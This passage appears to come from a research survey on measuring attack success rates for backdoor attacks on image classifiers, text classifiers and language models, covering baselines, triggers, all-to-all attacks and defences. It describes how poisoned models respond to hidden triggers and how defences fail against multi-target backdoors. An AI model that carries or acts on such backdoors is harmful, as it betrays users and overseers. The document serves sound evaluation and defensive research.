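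*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), another platform for comparing attacks and defences, defines ASR as the number of successful trials divided by the total. It does not specify whether a trial can start from a target-class image, but its results suggest that it can. For each attack and setting, the researchers built 10 backdoored networks and tested each on 100 triggered inputs. One of the attacks, ESB, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a separate module that overwrites the prediction with t when it recognises the trigger. The module recognises only near-exact copies of the trigger and fails when the trigger is 80% transparent. The network then acts as an ordinary classifier, yet the reported ASR was 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, close to the share of images that belong to any one class in each dataset.

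Those figures are close to one over the number of classes, as expected if target-class images count. Without them, the CIFAR-10 figure should have been far lower. The platform's unpoisoned CIFAR-10 networks were between 92% and 95% accurate, so they would misclassify less than 1% of inputs, on average, into any one wrong class. Results on a ten-class subset of ImageNet fit the same pattern. With a mostly transparent trigger, six different attacks had ASRs between 11.2% and 12.0%. Such close agreement between unrelated methods is easy to explain if nearly all of that figure comes from correctly classified target-class images.

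If this reading is right, it affects one of the platform's findings. Pang and colleagues observed that attacks tend to be less effective on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and suggested that it is harder to force inputs from every class into one label when there are more classes. Part of the fall may come from the denominator, because the target class is a tenth of CIFAR-10 but only a hundredth of CIFAR-100. The table shows four of their eight attacks, with the reported ASR and the value of s that follows from it if target-class images were counted and r = 1, in per cent:

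| Attack | Reported, CIFAR-10 | Reported, CIFAR-100 | Fall | s, CIFAR-10 | s, CIFAR-100 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4 | 64.5 | 7.9 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 5.2 |
| TrojanNN | 91.5 | 89.8 | 1.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 0.9 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 52.1 | 42.8 | 9.3 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 4.6 |
| ESB | 10.3 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

With the correction, the fall in success rate shrinks by about a third for BadNets and by about half for TrojanNN and Reflection Backdoor. It almost disappears for ESB, as expected, because that attack failed on both datasets. Three of the four attacks still do somewhat worse with 100 classes, so the finding holds, but the effect is smaller than in the published figures.

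### What released code counts

If a definition of ASR leaves unclear whether target-class inputs count, the evaluation code can settle it. Nguyen and Tran report a success rate near 100% on every dataset and released the code behind their experiments. Their evaluation script classifies each test image before and after warping it. In the all-to-one setting, it compares every prediction on a warped image with the target label, even if the image already has that label. It then divides the number of matches by the total number of test images, so the ASR covers all inputs. Clean accuracy has the same denominator.

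This makes almost no difference to their results because the attack is strong. The published ASR of 99.55% on CIFAR-10 means s is at least 99.50%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted into eight groups by features such as smiling, the ASR was 99.33%. Even if half of the test images had belonged to the target group, s would have been at least 98.7%. The same script would mislead someone who reused it to test a defence, because a fully repaired network would still have an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10.

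Wu and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorBench, can produce either figure. According to its guide, *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset*, the code takes a clean dataset and a list with a 0 or a 1 for each input, and adds the trigger only to the inputs marked 1. An evaluator who marks every test input and scores the marked ones gets the ASR over all inputs, while one who marks only inputs from other classes gets the ASR over non-target inputs. The guide does not specify which test inputs to mark. The code also stores each triggered image's original label beside the attacker's, so an evaluator can separate the target class afterwards and calculate r and s from the same run.

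BackdoorBox, an open-source Python toolbox that reimplements more than a dozen attacks, has a setting for whether ASR counts target-class inputs. Its example for ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks each image and pads the edges to disturb a trigger in the corner, sets the metric to "ASR_NoTarget", which, judging by its name, excludes those inputs. Papers that report results from the toolbox are clearer if they give the full metric name, because "ASR" alone doesn't show whether target-class inputs were counted.

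The toolkit BackdoorMBTI, which handles images, text, audio and video, has a less clear option. *Poison Dataset Wrapper*, its guide to the code that prepares poisoned data, says that every sample gets the target label in test mode. The denominator of an ASR scored against those labels therefore depends on which samples the poisoned test file contains. The guide describes a switch called "pop", off by default, as removing every class except the target, though an evaluator might expect it to remove the target class instead. Taken literally, that description would leave only target-class inputs, which need no attack, and the resulting "ASR" would be r, which is close to 100% for any accurate network that ignores the trigger.

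## Separating the trigger's effect from ordinary errors

Leaving target-class inputs out of the ASR removes one kind of success that the attacker did nothing to earn, but other kinds remain. When a network labels a triggered input from another class t, the backdoor is only one possible reason:

- The network may have made the same mistake without the trigger. Any classifier of film reviews misreads some negative reviews as positive.
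- The trigger may damage the input. Sunglasses hide part of a face, and a review rewritten in the style of the Bible looks like nothing in the training data.
- The trigger may change what the input means. If the rewriting turns a negative review into a positive one, the network is right to call it positive.

A network with no backdoor would also output t in these cases. The baseline ASR measures how often this happens, and is the ASR of the reference model (trained on unpoisoned data) on the same triggered inputs. Below, ASR is computed over non-target inputs unless stated otherwise.

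### The baseline to expect

Suppose a clean model has accuracy a on a task with K classes, and the trigger has no effect on it. It mislabels a share 1 − a of the inputs. Each mislabelled input from outside the target class could have gone to any of K − 1 wrong classes, one of which is t. If the errors spread evenly, then

baseline ASR = (1 − a) / (K − 1)

For a CIFAR-10 network with 93% accuracy, the baseline is 7% / 9, or about 0.8%. For a two-class text classifier with 90% accuracy, it is 10%, because every mistake on a non-target input lands in the target class. *WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) derives the two-class formula, ASR = 1 − accuracy, for a clean model, assuming that the trigger never changes the model's prediction and that the model is as accurate on non-target inputs as on the whole test set.

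Their results allow a check on both formulas. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, on three datasets after removing every poisoned text, and then measured its ASR on triggered texts. IMDb and SST-2 contain film reviews with two labels, and AG News contains news stories on four topics. The table compares the formula's prediction, worked out from the model's clean accuracy, with the measured baseline, in per cent:

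| Dataset | Word trigger: predicted | Measured | Sentence trigger: predicted | Measured | Syntactic trigger: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 15.39 | 16.72 | 15.69 | 14.09 | 15.28 | 16.40 |
| SST-2 | 8.35 | 12.73 | 8.75 | 14.93 | 9.06 | 12.53 |
| AG News | 1.91 | 3.05 | 2.01 | 3.19 | 1.98 | 3.23 |

The formula works well on IMDb, but its estimates are too low on the other two datasets. The triggers explain little of the gap on SST-2, where adding the word trigger left about 98% of the clean model's predictions unchanged. A more likely cause is that the model favours one label when it makes errors. The target label on SST-2 was "positive", so a model biased towards "positive" makes more of the errors that count as attack successes. Jin and colleagues also attribute errors in their SST-2 estimates to a bias towards one label.

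If a model leans away from the target class, its baseline can be tiny even when the model is poor. One of their comparison methods, XClass, learns from class names without seeing the training labels. Its clean accuracy on SST-2 was 78.35%, so the formula predicts a baseline of 21.65%, but its ASR with the word trigger was 2.09%. Nearly all its mistakes must have been positive reviews that it classified as negative. The formula can therefore give a rough estimate before an experiment, but researchers still need to measure the baseline.

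### Scoring only inputs that the network first gets right

The simplest correction needs no second model. The evaluator runs the network on each test input without the trigger, discards the inputs it gets wrong, and computes the ASR on the rest. Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, a method for removing backdoors, define it as

conditioned ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t and f(x) = y ]

To see how this changes the figure, divide the non-target inputs by the network's answer before the trigger is present. Let c be the share it labels correctly, e the share it already labels t, and w the share it gives some other wrong label, so that c + e + w = 1. Let s_c, s_e and s_w be the rates at which the triggered versions of these inputs receive t. Then the ordinary ASR is

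s = c·s_c + e·s_e + w·s_w

and the conditioned ASR is s_c alone. Inputs that the network already labels t will mostly keep that label, so s_e is close to 1. If the trigger works equally well on the other misread inputs and on the correctly read ones (s_w = s_c), the formula simplifies to

s_c = (s − e) / (1 − e)

The conditioned figure is lower than the ASR by e·(1 − s_c), which is at most e and approaches zero as the ASR approaches 100%. On a two-class task with e = 10%, an ASR of 99% becomes 98.9%, 55% becomes 50%, and 10% becomes 0%. On CIFAR-10 with e = 0.8%, an ASR of 50% becomes 49.6%.

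The condition therefore matters most when the ASR is very low, as it is after a successful repair. Yan and colleagues report an ASR of 0.02% for one repaired CIFAR-10 network with 94.05% clean accuracy. If the network's errors were spread evenly across the classes, ordinary mistakes would put about 0.7% of non-target images in the target class, so an ASR computed without the condition could hardly have been that low.

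Their paper is unclear about which network must classify an image correctly without the trigger for that image to count. The formula uses the network being scored, but the text beneath it refers to the backdoored network. The two readings differ after a repair because the repaired network makes different mistakes. Fine-tuning, one of the rival methods they tested, lowered average clean accuracy from 94.95% to 90.57%. The formula excludes from the denominator any images that the repair caused the network to misclassify. If those are also the images that a trigger flips most easily, the ASR falls partly because the repair made the network less accurate on clean images. Scoring both networks on the same images avoids this problem.

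Conditioning removes only the mistakes that the network makes without the trigger. Suppose a clean network misclassifies 80 of 1,000 negative reviews, and rewriting all 1,000 in biblical style makes it misclassify another 120. If poisoning has no effect, the poisoned network's ASR is 200 / 1,000, or 20%, and its conditioned ASR is 120 / 920, or 13%, although no backdoor exists. The remaining 120 successes occur because the rewriting damaged the reviews or changed their meaning.

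Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, use the same condition to exclude errors unrelated to the backdoor. Their networks read a handwritten digit and add it to, or multiply it by, a second digit supplied as a number. One attack, FTrojan, failed to plant a backdoor in these tasks. An ordinary network was at least 97% accurate on clean images after the failed attack, so its conditioned ASR should have been near zero unless the trigger damaged the digits. The published figures vary with the target:

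| Task and target | Digit pairs with that true answer | Published ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 9 | 10 in 100 | 10.2% |
| Sum of 13 | 6 in 100 | 5.9% |
| Product of 0 | 19 in 100 | 19.0% |
| Product of 24 | 4 in 100 | 3.8% |
| Product of 13 | 0 in 100 | 0.0% |

The match suggests that the evaluation counted inputs whose true answer was the target, although the printed formula excludes them. Damage is a poor explanation for the 19%. When products that really are 0 are excluded, the supplied number is never 0, so the network would have had to misread 19% of the digits as 0. If the evaluation did count those inputs, the lowest scores overstate the trigger's effect, but the scores for the stronger attacks in the same tables are barely affected.

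### Trying a wrong key

Another control keeps the poisoned network and changes the trigger. Chen and colleagues, whose face recognition attack used a pair of glasses as the key, also tested other glasses, other blended pictures and other photographs. Every wrong key had a success rate of 0%. Different sunglasses hide about as much of a face as the right ones, so this comparison accounts for errors caused by covering part of the face, which conditioning does not. It also requires no clean model.

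Chen and colleagues also counted predictions with the right key only if they cleared a 0.85 confidence threshold. In the attack keyed to a single photograph, the backdoored network's confidence was close to 1, so the threshold would remove low-confidence mistakes but almost none of the attack's successes. For wrong keys, they dropped the threshold and counted any prediction of the target person. Both choices made the test of the attack stricter.

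The 0% result is weak evidence about ordinary errors because the system distinguished 1,283 people. At the clean network's 97.83% accuracy, evenly spread errors would assign about 0.002% of photographs to any one wrong person, or less than one of the 12,830 test images. The test mainly shows that the network had learned a particular pair of glasses rather than glasses in general.

When a wrong key does work, the result is ambiguous. The edit may be damaging the input, or the network may have learned a looser trigger than the attacker intended. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports a case where further controls distinguished the two. Its target is a model that steers a robot from camera images and written instructions, and the backdoor needs both a certain state of the scene and a tag in the instruction. The trained tag, [DISRUPT], made the robot fail in 67% of trials. Two tags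 that the attacker had never used, [KEY] and [STOP], caused failures in 48% and 32%. Plain phrases such as "attack now" caused none, and neither did an instruction with no tag. Ordinary failures therefore can't account for the 48%, and the model had evidently learned to respond to bracketed tags in general.

*BadEngram* (2026) applies similar controls to a language model whose trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The exact sequence had an ASR of 96.60%. Reversing the tokens lowered the ASR to 0.12% and shuffling them lowered it to 0.08%, both close to the rate for a matched clean model, so the presence of rare tokens was not enough to trigger the backdoor. But the first five tokens alone had an ASR of 79.75%. The backdoor therefore depends on token order but does not need the full sequence, which could not be inferred from the 96.60% ASR alone. *Poisoning Attacks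 on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports this kind of test as "near-trigger accuracy" alongside clean accuracy, and found that both stayed high.

### Subtracting the baseline

A clean model shows most directly what poisoning added. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained pairs of text classifiers, one on clean data and one on partly poisoned data, and tested both on the same triggered texts. They call the gap the attack success rate difference, or ASRD:

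ASRD = | ASR of poisoned model − ASR of clean model |

They compared three kinds of trigger. A word trigger inserts a fixed word, a syntactic trigger rewrites the sentence to fit a grammatical template, and a style trigger rewrites it as poetry, song lyrics, Shakespeare or the Bible. Attackers favour the last two because the result reads like natural text. These are some of the results, in per cent. OLID is a dataset of offensive language, and an LSTM is an older type of network for text:

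| Trigger | Dataset | Network | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | SST-2 | BERT | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Syntactic | OLID | BERT | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | BERT | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Syntactic | SST-2 | LSTM | 47.59 | 93.08 | 45.49 |
| Style (poetry) | SST-2 | BERT | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 |
| Style (Bible) | Hate speech | BERT | 89.55 | 90.67 | 1.12 |

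The word trigger's baseline of 8.92% is about what the two-class formula predicts for a model with 91% accuracy. The style trigger on hate speech had a much higher baseline, between 88% and 91% across four styles and three networks, and poisoning raised most of these figures by only a point or two. Reporting an ASR of 90% for this attack would therefore credit the backdoor with something the rewriting did by itself. It could also make a successful defence seem to have failed, because removing the backdoor completely would leave the ASR at 89%. Shen and colleagues left hate speech out of their own defence experiments for this reason.

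Their broader conclusion, that most successes of these natural-looking attacks do not come from the trigger, fits the style attack but not the syntactic one. Even on SST-2 with BERT, where the syntactic attack's baseline is fairly high, its ASR falls by about three-quarters without poisoning.

Shen and colleagues offer two explanations for the high baselines. One is that rewriting produces unusual inputs. A detector based on text predictability flagged 21.1% of the SST-2 test sentences rewritten as poetry. The other is that rewriting changes the true label. They searched for such cases with a method for finding mislabelled data, read the candidates, and found sentences for which the attacker's label was correct, such as "this is the lame horror, but it is lame" with a negative target. They don't report how often this happens. Even if the clean model had assigned every flagged sentence to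 the target class, unusual inputs would explain only 21 of the 79 points in the poetry baseline. Ordinary errors might add about 10. Changed labels would have to be very common to explain the rest, so a good part of the baseline remains unexplained.

A baseline also doesn't carry over from one experiment to another. Like Shen, Jin and colleagues used a syntactic trigger on SST-2 with BERT, but they measured a baseline of 12.53%, half of Shen's 25.46%. The poisoned models' scores were within 2 points of each other (96.47% for Jin and 98.18% for Shen), but the differences from baseline were 84 and 73 points. Results on hate speech vary even more. Kirci and Gursoy found that a style attack on a hate speech dataset had an ASR near zero when only 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, which is hard to reconcile with a clean-model baseline of 89%. A different target label could explain this, because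 rewriting that makes hateful posts look harmless would help an attacker who wants posts approved and hinder one who wants them blocked.

### What the difference hides

The absolute value in Shen's formula discards the sign, so an attack that backfires can look like a success. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022), by a different group, reports a result that shows the problem. The paper studies networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, and the attacker poisoned only the images used for this early training. With one trigger pattern, the clean model's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 57.61% and the poisoned model's was 0.00%. Poisoning had stopped the trigger from working, but the ASRD would be 57.61 points, which suggests a fairly strong attack. A signed difference of −57.61 avoids the mistake. Signed differences also average out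 to about zero over repeated runs of a useless attack, whereas absolute differences are never negative and so do not cancel.

The same study shows why the baseline needs measuring for images too. A different trigger had an ASR of 53.04% on CIFAR-10, only 2.83 points above the clean model's 50.21%. The clean model was 68.95% accurate, so its baseline would have been about 3.5% if its errors were spread evenly across the classes. The study's baselines may include target-class images, which would add up to 10 points, but most of the 50% must come from the trigger's effect on an unpoisoned network. Subtracting the baseline also cancels most of the target-class contribution, provided that both models recognise that class equally well.

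A high baseline causes a different problem, because it limits how large the difference can be. If the clean model already sends 89.55% of triggered inputs to the target class, a perfect backdoor can add only 10.45 points. Small differences may therefore reflect either a weak backdoor or a lack of room. Dividing by the room available separates the two:

share of remaining inputs captured = (poisoned ASR − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

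This formula matches the one for conditioned ASR, except that it uses the clean model's errors on triggered inputs instead of the poisoned model's errors on untriggered ones. It assumes that the poisoned model still assigns to t the inputs that the clean model did. For the Bible style on hate speech, the result is 1.12 / 10.45, or 11%, so that backdoor is weak by either measure. For poetry on SST-2, it is 13.90 / 20.55, or 68%. The backdoor therefore caused the model to assign to t about two-thirds of the reviews that rewriting alone had not, which the 13.90-point difference does not show. For the syntactic trigger on SST-2 with BERT, the result is 98%. The adjusted figure becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%, because it is then based on very few inputs.

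### Whether the cause matters to the attacker

One could reasonably object that an attacker benefits from any misclassification. A person who wants a hateful post to pass a filter succeeds whenever it passes, whether the filter was poisoned, confused by the style or just wrong. On this view, plain ASR is the right measure of danger, and subtracting a baseline understates the harm.

The objection is sound for a user who needs to know how often triggered inputs will get through, but it does not justify calling the result a backdoor's success. If rewriting alone gets 89% of posts through, the attacker does not need the poisoning, and the method is an adversarial attack, which fools an unmodified model by changing its input. Shen, Jiang and colleagues recommend comparing such a method with established adversarial attacks like TextFooler, and using ASRD only when the method's inventors present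 it as a backdoor.

The objection also fails where the edit changes the meaning. An attacker who wants an insult approved gains nothing if the edit removes the insult. Comparing against a clean model can't reveal this, because its output is the same whether it misclassifies an insult or correctly classifies a text that no longer contains one. *BITE* (2022), which presents an attack on text classifiers, therefore separately measures "label consistency", which is whether the edit preserves the original label.

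The figures answer different questions:

| Figure | Question it answers | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | How often does a triggered input get the attacker's label? | The poisoned model |
| Conditioned ASR | How often does the trigger overturn a correct answer? | The same model's answers without the trigger |
| Wrong-key rate | Do other, similar edits work too? | Alternative triggers |
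| Baseline ASR | How often would the trigger work without poisoning? | A clean model |
| Signed difference | How much did poisoning add? | Both models |

### Baselines in recent papers

Some recent work does report baselines. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* computes the ASR for the backdoored network and its clean counterpart on the same triggered images, and treats the difference as the backdoor's effect. This comparison is essential because the attacker optimises the trigger to push images from one class towards another. The optimised triggers also fool the clean network, though less reliably, so the plain ASR would include misclassifications that the trigger causes without the altered weights. *BadEngram* likewise compares its scrambled triggers with a matched clean model.

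Standard definitions still omit the baseline, which is a clean model's ASR. Abad and colleagues define ASR only for the poisoned model in their 2025 review of defences, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) does not list a clean model's ASR among its metrics. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* includes a clean model in its notation but defines ASR only for the backdoored one. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) excludes target-class inputs from its ASR but does not correct for ordinary errors.

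Counting ordinary errors as the trigger's effect usually inflates ASR by less than a percentage point for a small patch on an accurate ten-class image network. The inflation can be far larger for optimised triggers and for two-label text classification, where rewriting alone can produce most of the reported ASR.

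## All-to-all attacks and other target rules

An attacker need not want the same label from every triggered input. The target can depend on the input's true class, and papers write such a rule as a function c that takes the true label y and returns the label the attacker wants. If c always returns the same label, the attack is all-to-one. The usual all-to-all attack moves every class to the next one in order:

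c(y) = (y + 1) mod K

K is the number of classes, numbered from 0 to K − 1, and "mod K" sends the last class back to 0. With digits, the attacker wants a triggered 0 to come out as 1, a triggered 7 as 8 and a triggered 9 as 0. The ASR is

ASR = (number of test inputs with f(T(x)) = c(y)) / (number of test inputs)

This denominator includes every class because c(y) never equals y. The target is always a wrong label, so a correct prediction on a triggered image always counts as a failed attack. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for detecting backdoors, uses a single ASR formula for every target rule and keeps all test inputs in it, even in all-to-one attacks.

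### One confusion matrix, two scores

A confusion matrix counts how often a network gives each answer for each true class. Suppose an evaluator adds the trigger to 300 images, 100 from each of three classes, and gets these answers:

| True class | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 90 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 12 |

Under the all-to-all rule, the successes are the 90 images of class 0 classified as 1, the 85 of class 1 classified as 2 and the 80 of class 2 classified as 0. The ASR is 255 / 300, or 85%.

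If the evaluator scores the same answers as if the attack were all-to-one with target 1, the successes are the answers in the middle column. The ASR is 108 / 300 = 36% over all inputs and 98 / 200 = 49% over non-target inputs. The backdoor is strong, but both figures are mediocre because the evaluator used the wrong rule. Even a perfect all-to-all backdoor sends only one of the K − 1 non-target classes to any one label. With classes of equal size, it scores 50% over non-target inputs when there are three classes and 11% when there are ten.

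An all-to-one backdoor also scores poorly under the all-to-all rule. A perfect one labels all 300 images as class 1, which is the correct all-to-all answer only for images from class 0, so it scores 33%. A useless network that gives every image the same label also scores 33%, though it can score 100% under the all-to-one rule.

### The ceiling and the floor

A network needs only to detect the trigger to output a single target, but to output c(y) it must also identify the true class. Suppose a network detects the trigger every time, identifies the true class of a share a of the triggered images, and then shifts its answer by one. When it identifies the class correctly, it outputs c(y). When it mistakes the class for another class z, it outputs c(z), which is wrong because the rule sends no two classes to the same label. Its ASR is therefore exactly a. If the trigger doesn't make images harder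 to recognise, a equals the clean accuracy, so a network with 92% clean accuracy can be expected to reach an all-to-all ASR of about 92% at best.

A network that ignores the trigger sets the floor. As in an all-to-one attack, its baseline ASR is (1 − a) / (K − 1) if its errors spread evenly. For a network that notices the trigger in a share d of the images and treats the rest as ordinary,

ASR = d·a + (1 − d)·(1 − a) / (K − 1)

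With ten classes and a = 92%, the ASR rises from 0.9% at d = 0 to 92% at d = 100%. With two classes and a = 90%, the range is narrower, from 10% to 90%.

Published results sit close to this ceiling. Nguyen and Tran tested their warping attack, WaNet, under both rules on four datasets, including GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Liu and colleagues (2023) did the same on CIFAR-10 with two older triggers, the *BadNets* patch and a blended pattern. The last column divides the all-to-all ASR by the same network's clean accuracy. All figures are in per cent:

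| Trigger and dataset | All-to-one ASR | All-to-all ASR | Clean accuracy, all-to-all network | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, MNIST | 99.86 | 95.90 | 99.44 | 96.4 |
| Warp, CIFAR-10 | 99.55 | 93.36 | 94.43 | 98.9 |
| Warp, GTSRB | 98.78 | 98.31 | 99.39 | 98.9 |
| Warp, CelebA | 99.33 | 78.58 | 78.73 | 99.8 |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 93.37 | 94.29 | 99.0 |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 90.12 | 93.75 | 96.1 |

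The lowest ASR in the table, 78.58% on CelebA, is almost 21 points below the all-to-one figure. Nguyen and Tran attribute their lower all-to-all rates to the target varying from input to input. On CelebA, low clean accuracy accounts for nearly all of the drop, since the network classifies only 78.73% of clean faces correctly and the attack succeeds about as often. The MNIST ASR of 95.90% is much higher but further below the network's clean accuracy on that dataset.

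Gu and colleagues ran the first of these attacks, on handwritten digits. They again measured error against the attacker's labels, here the shifted ones. These are the backdoored network's errors, in per cent:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
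| Triggered images | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The average error of 0.56% means an ASR of 99.44%, compared with a clean accuracy of 99.52%. The network misclassifies 9 most often without the trigger, and the attack also fails most often on 9. For 1, 7 and 8, ASR was higher than clean accuracy by about one image per digit, so clean accuracy is not an exact ceiling on ASR.

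The attacks on single pairs of digits had error rates of at most 0.09%, well below the network's ordinary error rate. In those attacks, every triggered training image has the same label, so the network can succeed without recognizing the digit.

An attack can exceed the ceiling if the trigger itself carries information about the target. *Impart* (2024) reports an all-to-all ASR of about 74% on Tiny-ImageNet, using a ResNet18 network with a test accuracy of only 59.12%. An earlier attack called LIRA reached 59%, as the ceiling predicts. *Impart* computes each perturbation from the target label, which the attacker works out from the true class, so the network doesn't have to infer the target from the original image alone. Such a perturbation may also fool an unpoisoned network, so the result should be reported with a baseline ASR.

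### Attacks with several target classes

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, study the rules between all-to-one and all-to-all. The attacker sorts the K classes into X groups and gives each group its own target, using one trigger throughout. They first tested simple rules, with random groups for two, five and eight targets and the next-class rule for ten. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a small white square, then applied six published defences. The table gives the mean ASR over five runs, in per cent:

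| Targets (X) | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Victim and Beneficiary | IBD | SCALE-UP | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 46.6 | 90.3 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 5.8 |

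Without a defence, adding a second target lowers the attack success rate by 8.2 points, and adding the next eight lowers it by only 2.5 more in total. Part of the drop occurs because the network must use the input's true class to choose between targets, which is unnecessary when there is only one. Errors between classes that share a target do no harm, so mistaking a cat for a dog doesn't matter if both go to the same target.

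An extended version of the paper (2025) reports 91.7% accuracy for the clean network, which is roughly the ceiling on attack success with ten targets. With two groups of five classes, the ceiling rises to about 95.4%, because only five-ninths of the mistakes cross from one group to the other if errors are evenly spread. The measured rates are 5 to 6 points below these ceilings, so the networks also missed some triggers or recognised triggered images less accurately.

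The number of targets affects the ASR more when the attacker poisons fewer images. At a poison rate of 0.2%, the ASR was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

Wang and colleagues then looked for better rules. They train a separate network on clean data and average its internal features over each class to give every class a position. K-means clustering sorts the classes into X groups of nearby classes. A matching algorithm assigns each group a different target to maximize the total distance between classes and their targets. For two targets on CIFAR-10, one resulting rule sends cats, dogs and frogs to "truck" and the other seven classes to "dog".

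On CIFAR-10 this raised the ASR by an average of 5.2 points for two targets, 9.2 for five and 5.8 for ten. On CIFAR-100 the gains were 25.8 points for ten targets, 17.5 for 50 and 5.7 for 100. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a point of the clean network's.

Grouping accounts for most of the gain when there are few targets. With 20 targets on CIFAR-100, replacing the chosen groups with random ones lowered ASR by 23.84 points, while replacing the chosen targets lowered it by 0.83. This fits the ceiling argument, since good groups make the most common mistakes harmless. With as many targets as classes, every class is its own group, so only the choice of targets can help. The evidence that this choice helps is weaker. Across random all-to-all rules, the correlation between distance and ASR was 0.416, which the extended version describes as not statistically significant.

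An ASR for several targets therefore depends on the rule as well as the number of targets, so the tasks in two papers that both report "five targets" may differ greatly in difficulty. A random rule may also map a class to itself, which again raises the question of whether to count inputs that already belong to the target class.

The defences kept the ASR of every all-to-one attack at 12.1% or less, but left it above 70% in 14 of the 24 settings with more targets. Several defences rely on signs that appear only when an attack has a single target. For example, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that sends images to each class and flags a class whose trigger is unusually small, but no class stands out when there are several targets. Anti-Backdoor Learning depends on the network learning poisoned images faster than clean ones, but with ten targets the network learned the poisoned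 images more slowly.

Other results are more encouraging for defenders. Liu and colleagues' defence cut the all-to-all ASR on CIFAR-10 from 93.37% to 2.66% for the patch and from 90.12% to 1.48% for the blend. Popovic and colleagues adapted their detector to search for triggers using images from one source class at a time. The adapted detector perfectly separated clean networks from those with all-to-all WaNet and LIRA backdoors.

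The ceiling also makes defences harder to score. Suppose a repair leaves a network's trigger detection intact but halves its accuracy at recognising classes, from 92% to 46%. The all-to-all ASR falls to about 46%, and a reader could conclude that the repair had removed half of the backdoor. The table above gives only ASR, so its middling figures could reflect either a weakened backdoor or a damaged network. Clean accuracy after each defence would help to distinguish these cases.

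### Attacks on one source class

Some attacks are meant to work only on inputs from one class, called the source class, so the denominator of the success rate is the number of triggered inputs from that class. In the *BadNets* traffic-sign attack, the source class is stop signs, and the success rates were 94.2% for the bomb sticker, 93.7% for the flower sticker and 90.3% for the yellow square. *L-RED* (2020), which proposes a backdoor detector, defines the success rate as the share of test images from the source class or classes that the network assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger.

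All three rates are higher than the same networks' accuracy on clean stop signs, which was between 87.8% and 89.9%. The networks evidently didn't need to recognise a stop sign to classify it as a speed-limit sign. A sticker on a warning sign might have had the same effect, but the published success rates cover only stop signs.

If the attack is meant to be specific to its source class, triggered inputs from other classes should still be classified correctly. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) measured how often such inputs get the attacker's target label instead. They added 1,000 triggered pictures of cars, labelled as trucks, to CIFAR-10 and trained 25 networks for each of two faint triggers. ASR on test cars averaged 97.8% for one trigger and 97.4% for the other. They then put the trigger on images from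 each of the other eight classes and recorded the share classified as trucks, which they call the class collateral damage rate. This rate was high for many classes and networks. When their detector named the wrong source class, more than 88.4% of that class's triggered images were also classified as trucks.

The ASR on the source class doesn't show this, and computing ASR over all non-target classes is even more misleading. Suppose an attack on CIFAR-10 moves 97% of source-class images to the target class and no other images. Its ASR over all nine non-target classes would be 97% / 9, or 10.8%. An attack that was meant to affect only the source class but moves 97% of every class would score 97%, so the all-to-one formula gives the failed attack the higher score.

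Counting inputs from the other classes as successes when they keep their true labels is no better. An untouched network with 92% accuracy would then score about 83% by classifying nine of the ten classes as usual. The success rate on the attacked class and the accuracy on the other classes need separate denominators.

Collateral damage makes a backdoor easier to find. Xiang and colleagues point out that someone could discover a backdoor triggered by glasses just by putting on a pair. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, reduce the damage by also adding the trigger to training images from other classes and leaving their labels correct. This encourages the network to respond to the trigger only in images from the classes under attack.

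For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, this change lowered Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 94% to 48%, and that of the best detector in the study from 96% to 70%. The study reports collateral damage alongside ASR and clean accuracy, and scoring a source-specific attack requires all three.

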